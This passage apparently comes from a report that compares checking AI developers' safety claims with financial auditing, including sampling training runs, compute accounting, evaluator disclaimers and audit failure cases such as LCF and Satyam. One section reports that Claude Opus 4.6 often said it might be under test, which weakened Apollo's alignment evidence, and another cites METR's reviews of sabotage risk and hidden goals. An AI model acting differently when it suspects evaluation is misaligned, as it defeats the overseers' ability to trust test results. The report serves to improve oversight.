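| 1% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 29,956 |

An inspector who recognised only half of the breaches would be no more likely to find one at a 2% breach rate than a perfect inspector would be at a 1% rate.

In the earlier example, the signature had raised the evaluator's confidence in the claim to 87%, which matches the chance of detection above only by coincidence. If a false claim means that at least 2% of the runs broke the rule, a clean sample raises this confidence further:

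- Probability that the claim is true after a clean sample = 0.87 / (0.87 + 0.13 × 0.13) ≈ 98%

If a false claim could mean that only 1% of runs are bad, the chance that the sample includes a bad run is about 95%. A clean sample is very weak evidence that there isn't a single bad run among thousands, so the evaluator should inspect every run that contributed to the model under test and sample the others. A brief experiment that the developer abandoned matters less than the final stage of training.

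All of this assumes the list is complete. If the developer left the offending runs off it, the sample will be clean however large it is, and the evaluator's confidence should stay at 87%. Sampling therefore depends on another statement by the developer, that the list includes every run.

Of the 902 developers that signed in the earlier example, 784 made a true claim, 98 were honestly mistaken and 20 knew their claim was false. If the honest developers supply full lists of runs and the 20 leave out the runs that contradict their claim, sampling would expose about 85 of the 98 mistaken developers and none of the 20. A claim with a clean sample would then be about 96% likely to be true, and most of the remaining false claims would be deliberate.

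To test the list, the evaluator needs to start from a different record, such as the logs of the developer's computing hardware. It could pick jobs from the logs and check that each training job appears on the list. Brundage and colleagues recommend compute accounting, which means tracking the use of computing power to see whether the disclosed activities account for it. If the hardware worked for 50 million chip-hours and the listed activities account for 46 million, the developer has to explain the other 4 million. The gap may come from failed experiments or poor record-keeping. A short undisclosed run could easily go unnoticed in a gap that size, so the method works better for large runs.

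Compute accounting is also technically difficult, and Brundage and colleagues expect evaluators to take claims about computing power largely on trust at the lower assurance levels. They suggest comparing public documents with private ones and giving employees protected ways to report omissions. An employee who knows about an omitted run could report it even if it isn't in the logs.

### What an evaluator can write when evidence is missing

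The equivalent of a disclaimer would be a statement that the evaluator ran its tests but couldn't obtain particular evidence, and therefore reaches no conclusion about the risk. The evaluator should name the missing evidence and say whether the developer refused to provide it, didn't have it or ran out of time. If the gap affects only one question, the evaluator could decline to answer that question and still report on the others.

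This differs from writing that the evaluator "found no evidence" of a dangerous ability. Brundage and colleagues use this form in their example AAL-1 conclusion, which also states the length of the evaluation and the type of access. The wording is accurate, but it is reassuring only if the tests would probably have found the ability had it existed.

Apollo came close to a disclaimer in its work on Claude Opus 4.6. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes the passage from Anthropic's (2026) system card. Apollo received two early checkpoints, on 24 and 26 January. It found no egregious misalignment in preliminary testing, but the model often said it might be in a test, so Apollo didn't think its testing could provide much evidence about the model's alignment. If Apollo had reported only that it found nothing egregious, that would have sounded like a pass.

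METR uses several other forms of words, some of which have no close equivalent in auditing.

| Wording | Subject | Nearest equivalent in an audit |
|---|---|---|
| "not independently verified", and assumed true | OpenAI's statements about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (METR) | None: an auditor could not give a clean opinion on this basis |
| "cannot rule out" | A sudden break in the trend of AI progress (METR) | A general warning about the limits of the work |
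| Not a "robust measurement" | The time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR) | A qualification about one figure |
| "Uncertain" | Whether Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals (METR) | A qualification about one claim |
| "Significant issue(s)" with the analysis, but "Agree" | The overall sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 (METR) | A clean opinion, with the criticisms reported to the board |

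The last combination can be consistent, because an evaluator may have its own grounds for a conclusion that the developer has argued badly. In its review of Anthropic's February report, METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion about automated research on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own evaluations and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. METR's evaluations are stronger evidence than the lack of public reports, because a company that had automated its research might not announce it.

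Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, and they cite ISA 705 and its US counterpart as precedents. Financial auditors are more restrained than this suggests. They reconsider the risk of fraud after a refusal, but when they disclaim an opinion, they aren't declaring the accounts false. An evaluator should probably also treat a refusal as a reason for suspicion but not as proof that a claim is false, because a developer may withhold records to protect trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues also want audit reports to list anything left out and why, including any denial of access, so readers could draw their own inferences from a refusal.

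An evaluator may need the developer's permission even to publish a disclaimer, since OpenAI could have stopped METR from publishing some of its conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol. If a contract also treats the evaluator's requests as confidential, the developer could refuse to provide its training records and then stop the evaluator from saying so. The evaluator would therefore have to secure the right to report a refusal before the work began.

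## Financial audits in which reliance on management's word failed

Auditors have had rules against relying too much on management's word for decades, but some have still done so and given clean opinions on badly wrong accounts. In some cases they accepted a statement when they could have obtained better evidence. In others they asked for evidence, but management forged it or controlled how it reached them. Sometimes the people making the statements probably didn't know the statements were wrong.

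### Statements accepted in place of evidence

London Capital & Finance (LCF) sold bonds to the British public and lent the money to a few borrowers. When it went into administration (a UK insolvency procedure) in January 2019, it had issued about £237 million of bonds to 11,625 investors. Its borrowers couldn't repay, and the administrators expected bondholders to get back only 10% to 18% of what LCF owed them. Compensation schemes paid them about £172 million.

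PwC, the UK's largest audit firm, audited LCF's accounts for the year to April 2016 for a fee of £25,000. It later admitted the breaches set out in the FRC's *Final Settlement Decision Notice*, signed in January 2024. One breach concerned related parties. LCF's managing director signed a form that listed five, including himself and a close relative, but PwC then searched for others and found 76 parties related to him. According to Companies House, the public register of UK companies, he held several directorships that he had left off the form, and during the year he had been a director of two companies that borrowed from LCF.

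PwC decided that he hadn't understood the term "related party". It explained the definition and asked for a new form, which arrived unsigned and undated. The new form listed three directorships "that he should have resigned from" and six other resignations that had been filed late. A group that owned some of the borrowers also wrote to PwC, saying that he had left the boards of two borrowing companies by the end of June 2015 and that it had mistakenly failed to record this. PwC consulted two of its internal teams and accepted the dates in the letter over those in the public register.

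The dates mattered because, if LCF had treated those two companies as related parties, its published accounts would have shown that about 95% of its lending, by value, was to related parties. Prospective bond buyers would probably have wanted to know that.

The FRC found that PwC should not have taken the letter at face value, since nobody had explained why the dates differed or why the group hadn't corrected the register. PwC had tested a signed statement and found it badly incomplete, but then settled the contradiction with two more statements, one unsigned and the other from a business with links to the director. ISA 580 calls for further procedures when evidence conflicts in this way.

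PwC's charitable reading of the first form shows a bias that US regulators have warned about. *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, a 2022 statement by staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), cautions that even "trust but verify" can mislead auditors if they start from the belief that management is honest. The staff also advise scepticism about "new" evidence that management produces late in an audit to settle a contentious point.

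PwC relied on weak evidence elsewhere in the same audit. One borrower had apparently supplied a signed list of his assets, some of which belonged to his wife. PwC checked the land register for the house on the list but did not establish what else he owed, whether the values were fair, or whether LCF had a legal claim on any of the assets. A single invoice for £135,000 of consultancy work, apparently raised on the last day of the financial year, accounted for over 90% of LCF's reported profit. PwC inspected a copy of the invoice but did not confirm with the customer that it had agreed to pay.

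LCF's management was reluctant to let PwC write to the borrowers but agreed when PwC insisted. No borrower replied. Although PwC relied heavily on the managing director, it failed to ask him or the rest of management whether they knew of any fraud, as ISA 240 requires. PwC recorded only one question about fraud, which it put to LCF's outside accountants.

The FRC did not conclude that PwC had been dishonest or reckless, made no finding about the managing director, and could not determine whether a proper audit would have uncovered the problems. When the FRC signed the decision, the Serious Fraud Office was still investigating LCF, and no court had decided whether there had been a fraud.

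### The next year's audit

Ernst & Young (EY) replaced PwC for the following year's audit. By the end of that year, LCF's total assets had grown from about £10 million to £50 million. The same director was in charge. The FRC accepted in its *Final Settlement Decision Notice* on this second audit that EY could reasonably place "a degree of reliance" on what he said, at least while planning its work. EY went wrong by later giving his word "undue weight", particularly on matters where he could override the company's controls.

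He was reluctant to let EY contact the borrowers, and EY obtained no confirmations from them. This made it harder for EY to understand what happened on the day before the financial year ended, when LCF's largest borrower apparently transferred its whole debt to several newly formed companies. EY saw no document transferring the debt. It relied on management's explanation and on the new companies' loan agreements, which didn't match EY's own figures. For the largest new borrower, EY's working papers recorded a debt of £17.5 million, but the company had acknowledged in its loan agreement that it received £16.4 million. A reply from the borrower might have settled the amount or shown that it understood the deal differently.

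EY also wanted to know whether anyone checked that borrowers owned the property they had pledged as security. According to EY, LCF's lawyer said in an unrecorded meeting that he did. The lawyer would confirm in writing only that he did a "quick check" of Companies House to see that a company existed and who its directors were. The request for a written statement therefore revealed a large gap between what EY thought it had heard and what the lawyer would confirm in writing. EY still gave a clean opinion in February 2018, and LCF failed less than a year later.

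### Cases where the reliance was less direct

PwC's audit of Wyelands Bank for the year to April 2019 is a less clear example. Sanjeev Gupta, who owned the GFG Alliance group of steel and energy companies, had bought the bank in 2016, and GFG companies had introduced an estimated 84% of its business. The bank funded its lending mainly with deposits from more than 15,000 savers. In *Sanctions against PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP and Jonathan Hinchliffe* (2025), the FRC, the audit regulator, mainly criticised PwC for failing to understand the lending and the bank's exposure to GFG, and did not mention management's representations.

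But PwC also accepted some of the bank's positions too easily. GRIP's *FRC sanctions PwC for Wyelands Bank audit failures* summarises the decision as finding that the audit team was not sceptical enough when the bank refused to disclose what share of its business GFG had introduced. The bank's audit committee had reported the 84% figure in March 2019, so the bank could have disclosed it. PwC also failed to challenge the bank's assessment that it could stay in business.

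Better evidence was available from the bank's regulator, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA). The PRA had written to the bank about its weak risk controls in July 2018 and put it on a watchlist in June 2019. On 22 July 2019 it ordered an outside review of the bank's loans, and PwC signed its clean opinion four days later. The PRA stopped the bank from doing business with GFG companies that autumn. Depositors eventually got their money back, and the FRC did not allege that PwC's failings caused the bank to close.

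BDO's 2019 audit of NMCN, a construction group, is closer to simple over-reliance. NMCN went into administration in October 2021. Fountain Court Chambers, whose barristers acted for the FRC, reports in *BDO fined £2m for serious audit failures* (2026) that BDO failed to challenge management's assertions in important areas, including whether the company could stay in business. Many of the failings concerned long-term contracts.

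Construction accounts depend unusually heavily on what management says about the future. In an invented example, a builder has a £10 million contract, has spent £4 million on it and expects to spend another £4 million. It treats the job as half finished and records £5 million of revenue and £1 million of profit. If finishing the job will actually cost another £8 million, the contract will lose £2 million overall, and the builder has to record the whole loss now. Whether it records a £1 million profit or a £2 million loss depends entirely on an estimate that management controls. An auditor can test the estimate by comparing management's past estimates with the final costs, or by asking the engineers on site how far they have got.

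The PCAOB (2025) sanctioned a partner at the US firm Fruci & Associates who had approved clean opinions in audits of public companies without adequate work on material accounts, and in some instances without any work on them. For those accounts, the opinions were based on little more than management's figures.

### Forged evidence, and evidence that passed through the client's hands

Satyam Computer Services was a large Indian technology company with shares listed in the US. Its management recorded more than 6,000 false invoices as income. According to The Progressive Accountant's report on the US complaint, senior managers also forged bank statements and bank confirmations to show that customers had paid. This created over $1 billion in fictitious cash balances.

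The fraud ended on 7 January 2009, when the chairman, Ramalinga Raju, emailed SEBI, India's securities regulator, and admitted to large-scale manipulation of the accounts. He said that 5,040 crore rupees (a crore is 10 million) of the 5,361 crore in cash and bank balances on the company's September 2008 balance sheet, or about 94%, did not exist.

An auditor can normally catch an inflated cash balance by writing to the bank. Satyam's auditors, Indian affiliates of PricewaterhouseCoopers known together as PW India, collected bank confirmations but let Satyam send the requests and gather the replies. The PCAOB (2011) found that Satyam's management used these confirmations to cover up the inflated cash balance. So the auditors were in effect relying on management's own statements, though the confirmations looked like independent evidence.

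Satyam claimed to hold 1,782.6 crore rupees at the New York branch of Bank of Baroda in September 2008. According to BloombergQuint's *The Undoing of Price Waterhouse in the Satyam Scam Case*, SEBI found that the auditors had never asked the bank for independent confirmation in eight and a half years. The auditors replied that they had carried out verification and that Satyam's fixed deposit receipts appeared genuine. This is a weak defence, because competent forgeries also appear genuine.

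The SEC found that staff across PW India, not only on the Satyam audit, "routinely relinquished control" of cash confirmations to their clients and rarely followed up with the banks. The firms reviewed the quality of their work every year, but according to the SEC they did not notice this failure until after the confession.

Such a habit could easily survive because, with an honest client, an auditor gets the same replies whoever handles the letters, and letting the client do it is faster. If one client in 200 forged its confirmations (an invented figure), a firm that used the shortcut in 100 audits would still have about a 61% chance of never encountering a forgery, in which case its staff would reasonably feel that the method worked.

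The auditors' own file was unreliable too. When the PCAOB gave notice of an inspection in 2007, the audit team added a back-dated management letter and back-dated confirmation requests to debtors, according to The Progressive Accountant. The false dates would have made the work look timely to anyone who later read the file. The management letter may not have been a representation letter, since the term often means the auditor's letter to the company about weaknesses in its controls.

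The US regulators settled with the firms in 2011. PW India paid the SEC a $6 million penalty and had already replaced virtually all the senior managers responsible for audits, according to Accounting Today's *SEC Charges PwC Affiliates with Aiding Satyam Accounting Fraud*. The PCAOB's penalty was $1.5 million, in what Bloomberg Law's *An Introduction to the PCAOB Enforcement Program* describes as the board's largest settled case at the time. The two penalties together were less than 1% of the missing cash.

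Similar cases occurred in Europe. Parmalat, an Italian dairy group that collapsed in 2003, had supported a bank balance of several billion euros with a forged confirmation from Bank of America. Wirecard, a German payments company and a client of EY's German firm, collapsed in 2020 after €1.9 billion of its reported cash turned out to be missing. In all three companies the false figure was cash in a bank, which is among the easiest items in a set of accounts to check with an outsider, and auditors may have been less suspicious of it because of that.

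### Signers who did not know

It is much harder to document cases in which the signer was simply ignorant, as the finance director of Barings Futures allegedly was. Regulators' decisions about auditors rarely settle whether a manager who gave a false answer was lying, careless or confused. The FRC, for example, states in its notices that it makes no findings against anyone except the auditors.

The case of Babcock International, an engineering group that works mainly for public bodies, looks more like honest error. ISA 580 required its auditor, PwC, to obtain a statement from management that the 2019 and 2020 accounts complied with the accounting rules. The FRC's *Final Settlement Decision Notice* (2026) describes several respects in which the accounts did not comply.

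One error concerned bank accounts that Babcock managed as a pool. Babcock subtracted the overdrawn balances from those in credit and reported the result. Accounting rules allow this only if a company has an enforceable right to offset the amounts and intends to settle them that way, and Babcock did not meet this test. Its 2019 accounts showed cash of £275.2 million and borrowings of £53.9 million, when the correct figures were £844.7 million and £623.4 million. The error made Babcock's borrowings look much smaller but did not affect profit or net assets, which gives some reason to think that nobody intended to deceive.

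PwC's team had information that could have revealed this. In 2019 a bank's confirmation letter included the words "Details of any Set Off Arrangements", followed by a list of Babcock companies. The FRC found no evidence that the team had considered what this meant. A checklist the team used to review the accounts also stated, wrongly, that Babcock had not offset any such balances. Apparently nobody compared this answer with the bank's letter, which cast doubt on it.

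Another error came from an established policy. When aircraft manufacturers gave Babcock credit notes towards future purchases, it immediately recorded some of them as income, which the rules did not permit. An executive who had inherited this policy could have sincerely signed a statement of compliance. The FRC found no evidence that PwC had assessed whether the policy complied.

Babcock's new management announced a detailed review of the balance sheet in January 2021, with help from an outside accounting firm. PwC's own team, under the partner who had signed the two faulty audits, identified the material errors behind the restatements linked to the FRC's case. That partner had taken over in 2019 without a chance to speak to his predecessor, who had left suddenly, and the pandemic disrupted the second audit. People seem to have found the errors once they had the time and a reason to re-examine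 old decisions. Another routine statement of compliance would probably not have exposed them.

Directors can also be ignorant because they don't ask. The PRA fined Jay Hambro, a non-executive director of Wyelands Bank, £72,000 for failing to act with due skill, care and diligence (*Final Notice*, 2025). It found, among other things, that he had not made inquiries he should have. His case was not about a letter to the auditor, but the knowledge qualifier would let a director in that position sign such a letter truthfully.

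PwC treated LCF's managing director as having misunderstood the definition of "related party", which may have been right. But he was an equally poor source on LCF's related parties whether he had misunderstood the term or was hiding them. PwC therefore needed independent evidence about his directorships, and it could have looked for this without first deciding whether he was honest.

### How common these failures are

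Each year, audit regulators examine the auditor's files for a selection of audits and judge whether the evidence supports the opinion. The SEC staff wrote in 2022 that PCAOB inspections "consistently identify" concerns about how auditors respond to the risk of fraud. Their examples included auditors who had asked questions but done nothing to test the answers.

Inspections measure the quality of the evidence in the audit file. An inspector who finds that an auditor relied on a conversation hasn't shown that the accounts were wrong or that anyone lied. A file containing a false statement can also pass inspection, since a well-forged bank confirmation would look like strong evidence to an inspector who did not contact the bank.

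Enforcement figures are even less suited to measuring how common the problem is. The FRC's *Annual Enforcement Review 2026* (2026) reports that the regulator resolved 11 cases in 2025–26 and imposed £18.2 million in financial sanctions. Nine of the 11 cases concerned audits, and total sanctions had peaked at £48.2 million two years earlier, according to Board Agenda's *Audits improve but need consistent execution* (2026). In the US, the PCAOB brought 37 disciplinary actions against auditors in 2025, down from 51 the year before, and its penalties fell by half. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) links the fall to a change of leadership at the board. Auditors may also have improved, but that can't be determined from these figures.

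Regulators also handle many weak audits without a formal investigation. The FRC's *AEP Consultation Feedback and Decision Statement* reports 17 investigations since April 2023 under its audit enforcement procedure, and 31 matters handled through "constructive engagement", a less formal route.

Over-reliance on management is hard to count even among the published cases, because regulators seldom charge it under that name. The FRC's decisions on LCF and Babcock, and GRIP's summary of the Wyelands decision, do not list ISA 580 among the standards relevant to the auditors' breaches. The FRC instead charged the auditors with failing to obtain sufficient evidence or to exercise scepticism, so a search for breaches of ISA 580 would miss all four decisions.

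A missing representation letter is easier to identify than undue reliance on one. CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Nails New York CPA Firm for Multiple Audit Failures* describes a small firm that, among several other violations, obtained no written representations from management. The firm and its owner received a joint $40,000 penalty.

| Audit | Firm | What the firm accepted or failed to challenge | Fine on the firm | After discounts |
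|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCF, 2016 | PwC | A letter explaining away undisclosed directorships | £7 million | £4.9 million |
| LCF, 2017 | EY | The managing director's account of the loans | £7 million | £4.41 million |
| Wyelands Bank, 2019 | PwC | The bank's view that it could stay in business | £4.5 million | £2.89 million |
| NMCN, 2019 | BDO | Management's assertions about long-term contracts | £2 million | £1.33 million |
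| Babcock, 2019 and 2020 | PwC | Accounting policies that broke the rules | £5.5 million | £3.25 million |

For all of these audits except NMCN's, published figures also show fines of £33,412 to £105,000, after discounts, on the individuals who signed the reports. The fines don't measure investors' losses. According to the UK's financial regulator, the FCA (2024), LCF's administrators separately recovered up to £25.5 million from its former auditors, including PwC, in settlements without admission of liability.

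### The successes that nobody publishes

The published cases make representation letters look less useful than they are. Regulators investigate and publish their findings when a false statement goes undetected and the company collapses, but outsiders never hear about the finance director who reads the draft letter, remembers a side agreement and tells the auditor, who then corrects the accounts.

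Public failures alone can't show how often representation letters prevent a collapse. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a serious problem that the auditor doesn't know about. At 300 of them, being asked to sign the letter prompts someone to disclose the problem, which prevents a collapse. The other 700 sign anyway, and 50 of those later collapse in public. If the letters had no effect, all 1,000 would sign and, at the same rate, about 71 would collapse. An outsider would see either 50 failures or 71, with no visible successes, and couldn't tell whether the letters had helped 300 companies or none without knowing how many had problems to begin with.

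The LCF decisions offer a little evidence that requesting written statements can help, even though both audits failed. The managing director's first form gave PwC a definite claim to compare with the public register, and when PwC challenged him, he admitted to further directorships. When EY requested a written statement from LCF's lawyer, the lawyer would not confirm in writing what he had apparently said aloud. Both requests produced warnings that the auditors failed to act on.

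These are only two incidents at one company, and they concern a form and a lawyer's statement rather than the representation letter itself. Audit firms could produce better evidence from their own files by comparing each draft letter with the signed version and counting how often management changed a statement or disclosed something new before signing. They would also need to check whether management would have disclosed it without the letter, since other audit questions also prompt disclosures.

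### Lessons for anyone relying on a signed statement

The LCF audits suggest that someone who receives a statement should decide in advance what would contradict it and what would adequately explain a contradiction. Otherwise they may be tempted to accept any explanation they are given. For instance, a developer might state that it shared all its important elicitation techniques, and the evaluator might then fail to reproduce a benchmark score. If the developer replies by email that it used different settings, the evaluator should rerun the test with those settings rather than just file the email, as PwC mistakenly did with the letter about resignations.

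A spreadsheet of training runs that a developer exports and sends to an evaluator has much the same weakness as a bank confirmation that Satyam collected, because the party being checked handled the evidence. The evaluator could ask the developer to finalize the list of runs before telling it which ones will be inspected, then watch an employee retrieve those records from the live system. These precautions make sense even though known errors by AI developers have looked accidental. PW India's shortcut also seemed harmless with most clients, and an evaluator can't tell in advance which developer will falsify its records.

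Babcock shows why controls against forgery aren't enough. If the signers are sincerely wrong, the evaluator may receive genuine records and honest answers and still miss the error. The evaluator should ask when someone last examined the matter from scratch, and whether that person took part in the original decision. A developer that has given the same answer about its training for three models in a row may have checked each time, or it may have copied the answer from the previous questionnaire. The evaluator should also compare the developer's statement with documents it already holds. In Babcock, PwC had the bank's letter about set-off in its own files.

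## Who answers for a false representation in a financial audit

The FRC fined the auditors in the LCF, Wyelands, NMCN and Babcock cases because they had not gathered enough evidence or been sceptical enough. People who give an auditor a false statement can also face consequences, under separate rules. Most of those rules require proof that the person knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was, which makes them harder to use against someone who was mistaken.

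### The division of responsibility

Management answers for the accounts and for what it tells the auditor, while the auditor answers for the opinion and for gathering sufficient appropriate evidence to support it. Suppose a finance director leaves a $2 million loan out of the accounts and signs a statement that the company has recorded all its debts. She is responsible for both the accounts and the statement. If the auditor never wrote to the company's bank, the auditor is responsible for that failure, and the director's signed statement does not excuse it.

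Management and the auditor agree on this division before the work starts. ISA 210, the standard on the terms of an engagement, requires the auditor to get management's agreement that it is responsible for preparing the accounts, for the internal controls behind them, and for giving the auditor information and access to staff. If management will not agree, the auditor normally has to turn the job down. At the end of the audit, management confirms in the representation letter that it has carried out these duties. Paragraph 12 of ISA 580 requires the letter to describe them in words that match the original agreement, so management can hardly claim that it did not know about them.

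When management has already made a similar public statement because the law requires one, paragraph 15 of the FRC's edition allows the auditor to accept it in place of some or all of the compulsory representations. According to the guidance, the auditor should consider whether the statement covers the same duties, whether the right people gave or approved it, and whether its date is close enough to that of the auditor's report.

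### The UK offences

UK company law has two provisions on what directors and others tell auditors. Section 418 of the *Companies Act 2006* applies to companies that have an audit. Their directors' report must state, for each director, that:

- so far as the director is aware, there is no relevant audit information that the auditor does not know about
- the director has taken all the steps that a director ought to take to find any such information and to make sure the auditor has it.

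"Relevant audit information" means whatever the auditor needs to prepare the report. The steps a director must take include asking fellow directors and the auditors, and doing anything else the duty of reasonable care, skill and diligence requires.

A director who asked nobody may be able to sign the usual representation letter truthfully. The second part of the section 418 statement would be false in his case, because the test is what a reasonably careful director would have done. He commits an offence only if he knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was, and also failed to take reasonable steps to stop the board from approving the report.

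Section 501 covers more people. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly makes a materially misleading, false or deceptive statement to a company's auditor, orally or in writing, commits an offence if the statement conveys information that the auditor is entitled to require. An engineer who lies to an auditor in a meeting could therefore commit the same offence as a chief executive who lies in a representation letter. The maximum penalty under either section is two years in prison, an unlimited fine or both.

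The penalty for failing to provide the required information without delay is much lighter, only a modest fine, and there is no offence if providing it was not reasonably practicable. The auditor can also ask a court for an injunction. Someone with a serious problem to hide therefore risks less under section 501 by staying silent than by lying, although the silence may alert the auditor.

The UK government plans to abolish the directors' report but keep the section 418 statement, moving it to just above the directors' signature on the balance sheet. The government argues in the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Annex A* that the statement is important in "focusing the minds of directors" on giving auditors the information they need. Barbour (2026) reports in *UK Government issues long-awaited consultation on modernising corporate reporting* that the department opened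 a wider consultation on corporate reporting in September 2026.

A more ambitious plan to make directors answerable failed in January 2026, when the government dropped an audit reform bill after almost eight years of reviews and debate. The bill would have created a new regulator with powers over company directors as well as auditors. Board Agenda's *Government kills off audit reform bill* (2026) quotes a business minister as saying that the priority was economic growth and lighter administrative burdens.

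### The US provisions

In the US, SEC Rule 13b2-2 forbids directors and officers of companies that report to the SEC from making materially false or misleading statements to an auditor or leaving out material facts the auditor would need to avoid being misled. After Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, the SEC extended the rule to improper influence on auditors, such as coercion or manipulation, including by people acting under an officer's direction.

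The same act requires executives to sign certifications addressed to the public rather than the auditor. Under section 302, the chief executive and chief financial officer certify in each annual and quarterly report that, based on their knowledge, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and presents the company's finances fairly. They also certify that they have told the auditor and the audit committee about significant weaknesses in the company's financial controls, and about any fraud by management or by staff with important roles in those controls. Much of this also appears in the representation letter.

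Section 906 adds a separate certification with criminal penalties. An executive who certifies a report knowing it does not meet the requirements faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine. If the executive does so wilfully, the maximums rise to 20 years and $5 million.

These penalties are far heavier than the British ones, but they too depend on the signer's state of mind. A chief executive who certifies wrong figures believing them to be correct has not committed the section 906 offence, even if a more careful executive would have noticed the error.

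### United States v. Goyal

Prabhat Goyal was chief financial officer of Network Associates, the antivirus company better known as McAfee, from about 1997 to 2001. In 2007 a jury convicted him on 15 counts of securities fraud, making false filings and lying to the company's auditors at PwC. The judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison but let him stay free during his appeal, according to the Associated Press (2010). The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out every conviction in *USA v. Prabhat Goyal* (2010).

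The case concerned when Network Associates should have recorded revenue from its sales to a distributor, Ingram Micro. At the end of most quarters, the company sold Ingram Micro large quantities of software, offering discounts and rebates to close the deals. It recorded the revenue when it shipped the software, less an allowance for returns and rebates, a method called sell-in accounting. The prosecution argued that the company should have used sell-through accounting for these deals, recording the revenue only after the distributor had resold the software. Prosecutors did not claim that the company had invented any sales.

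On the securities counts, the prosecution had to show that the choice of accounting method materially changed the company's reported revenue. Both sides had agreed that using sell-through accounting for the whole business would have materially lowered reported revenue. But the prosecution claimed that the rules required this method only for the Ingram deals, and it gave the jury no evidence of how much those deals alone would have changed the total.

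After the verdict, prosecutors pointed out that the Ingram deals represented about 24% of revenue over the three years. The court replied that the jury had never seen this figure and that it was the wrong one. If a hypothetical company ships $50 million of software in a quarter and its distributor resells $48 million that quarter, counting shipments instead of resales changes revenue by only $2 million.

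The seven counts of lying to auditors rested on seven representation letters that Goyal had signed. He stated in them that the accounts complied with US accounting rules and that the company had fully disclosed all its sales terms to PwC. The prosecution had to prove that a statement was materially false and that Goyal knew it was false when he made it. The court explained that the statute behind Rule 13b2-2 allows prosecution only of people who act knowingly, and that the SEC could not write a rule that went further.

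Most of the evidence that the accounts broke the rules was weak. Rebates and price adjustments were acceptable under sell-in accounting if the company had set aside enough money to cover them, and no witness had calculated whether it had. The more damaging evidence was that a subsidiary called NetTools had promised to buy back specified quantities of unsold software from Ingram. These promises may not have been legally binding, but an Ingram employee testified that NetTools always met them, sometimes sending orders until two in the morning on the last day of a quarter. The court accepted that a jury could find that this arrangement broke the accounting rules, but it found no evidence that Goyal knew of a breach.

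The prosecution offered several reasons to infer that Goyal knew. He understood accounting, wanted to meet the company's revenue targets, and half his bonus depended on meeting corporate goals. The court thought this described almost any diligent finance chief. Two colleagues testified that they had seen accounting problems, but none that involved NetTools.

The evidence was stronger that Goyal's statement about sales terms was false. The company had not given PwC the letters setting out the terms of the Ingram deals. Goyal argued that PwC could find the same terms in Ingram's later rebate claims. A PwC auditor replied that a document issued in August did not help him decide how to account for a sale at the end of June. The court called the question close but accepted that a jury could find the statement false.

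The appeals court still found no proof that Goyal had deliberately misled PwC. A former controller said he had held the letters back because he believed Goyal wanted him to, but admitted that Goyal had never told him to. The controller had also left the company before the periods these charges covered. The trial judge had reasoned that the representation letters gave Goyal a duty to disclose the documents. The appeals court rejected this as a basis for conviction because it would have made every incomplete disclosure a crime, regardless of what the signer knew.

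Goyal's letters also show that the wording of a completeness statement can matter a great deal. "All sales terms" did not specify which documents PwC should receive or by when, so he could argue that later and less direct disclosure was enough. That argument would have been much harder to make if the letter had stated that PwC had received every signed agreement with a distributor by the date of the letter. Similarly, a developer's statement that it has shared "all elicitation techniques" does not specify whether the evaluator should have received the code or whether a description is enough.

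A more specific statement about the signer's own knowledge can be easier to disprove. The Ninth Circuit contrasted Goyal's case with *SEC v. Retail Pro*, a civil case in which a finance chief signed letters stating that he knew of no allegations of fraud, although his company's contract administrator had already emailed him a credible one. The email was evidence of what he had known, so the SEC did not have to settle a disputed accounting question to prove the statement false. In *SEC v. Espuelas*, the court found no violation because there had been no warning signs that the statements to the auditors were misleading.

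### Barings

In the English case *Barings v Coopers & Lybrand*, Baring Futures (Singapore), or BFS, sued Deloitte & Touche's Singapore firm over its 1992 and 1993 audits, which had failed to discover Nick Leeson's unauthorised trading. Leeson's losses eventually reached £791 million. (Coopers was also a defendant.) Deloitte argued in its defence that Simon Jones, the finance director, had deceived it by signing the representation letters for both audits.

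Under English law, a person commits deceit by making a false statement without believing it or without caring whether it is true. Deloitte claimed that Jones had no real basis for his statements and knew it. Accountancy Age's *D&T lawyers slam Leeson's old boss* reports that Deloitte's lawyers also complained that the letters left out disciplinary action against Leeson and the company, including a fine by the Singapore futures exchange. Because Jones had signed as a director, BFS would be liable for his deceit. Courts do not divide the blame in deceit cases. As Alcock explains, Deloitte argued that Jones's deceit would therefore "trump" its own negligence and free it from liability altogether.

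The judge, Mr Justice Evans-Lombe, ruled on this defence on 20 March 2002, before the main trial. He thought Jones was an unsatisfactory witness but rejected the defence because Deloitte had not shown that Jones was recklessly fraudulent in signing the inaccurate letters. He still considered the rest of the argument and, Mondaq reports, agreed with most of it. In his view, Deloitte would not have signed its audit opinions without the letters, Jones had intended the letters to lead Deloitte to sign, and BFS would have been responsible for Jones's fraud had there been one.

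This result was uncomfortable because auditors must obtain a letter in every audit. If a reckless signature could cancel an auditor's liability, the auditor might be safest with a client whose finance director signed the letter without checking it. The judge wrote that it would "be of concern" to him if Deloitte escaped liability completely because of a reckless letter from the management whose accounts it was checking. Insurance Times (2002) reported that the ruling might give a complete defence to auditors whom senior managers had deceived.

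The main trial gave that idea less support. Maitland Chambers' *Barings Plc (In Liquidation) v Coopers & Lybrand* (2003) summarises the judgment, which found Deloitte negligent in two respects. In the 1992 audit, Deloitte accepted an explanation for why Leeson had recorded a payment as received on 30 September when it arrived on 1 October. He had used the payment to hide a deficit in his secret account, 88888, and proper enquiries would have exposed him. In the 1993 audit, Deloitte failed to investigate figures suggesting that BFS was trading on its own account. The judge did not blame Deloitte for failing to test account 88888, which showed a balance of zero.

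Deloitte also tried to rely on lies that Leeson had told it. The judge held that BFS was responsible for those lies but that they were not the effective cause of Deloitte's loss, since Deloitte should have detected both the fraud and the lies that concealed it. Deloitte's claim that Jones had signed the letters negligently was not a complete defence either. The court would instead divide the loss according to each side's share of the fault.

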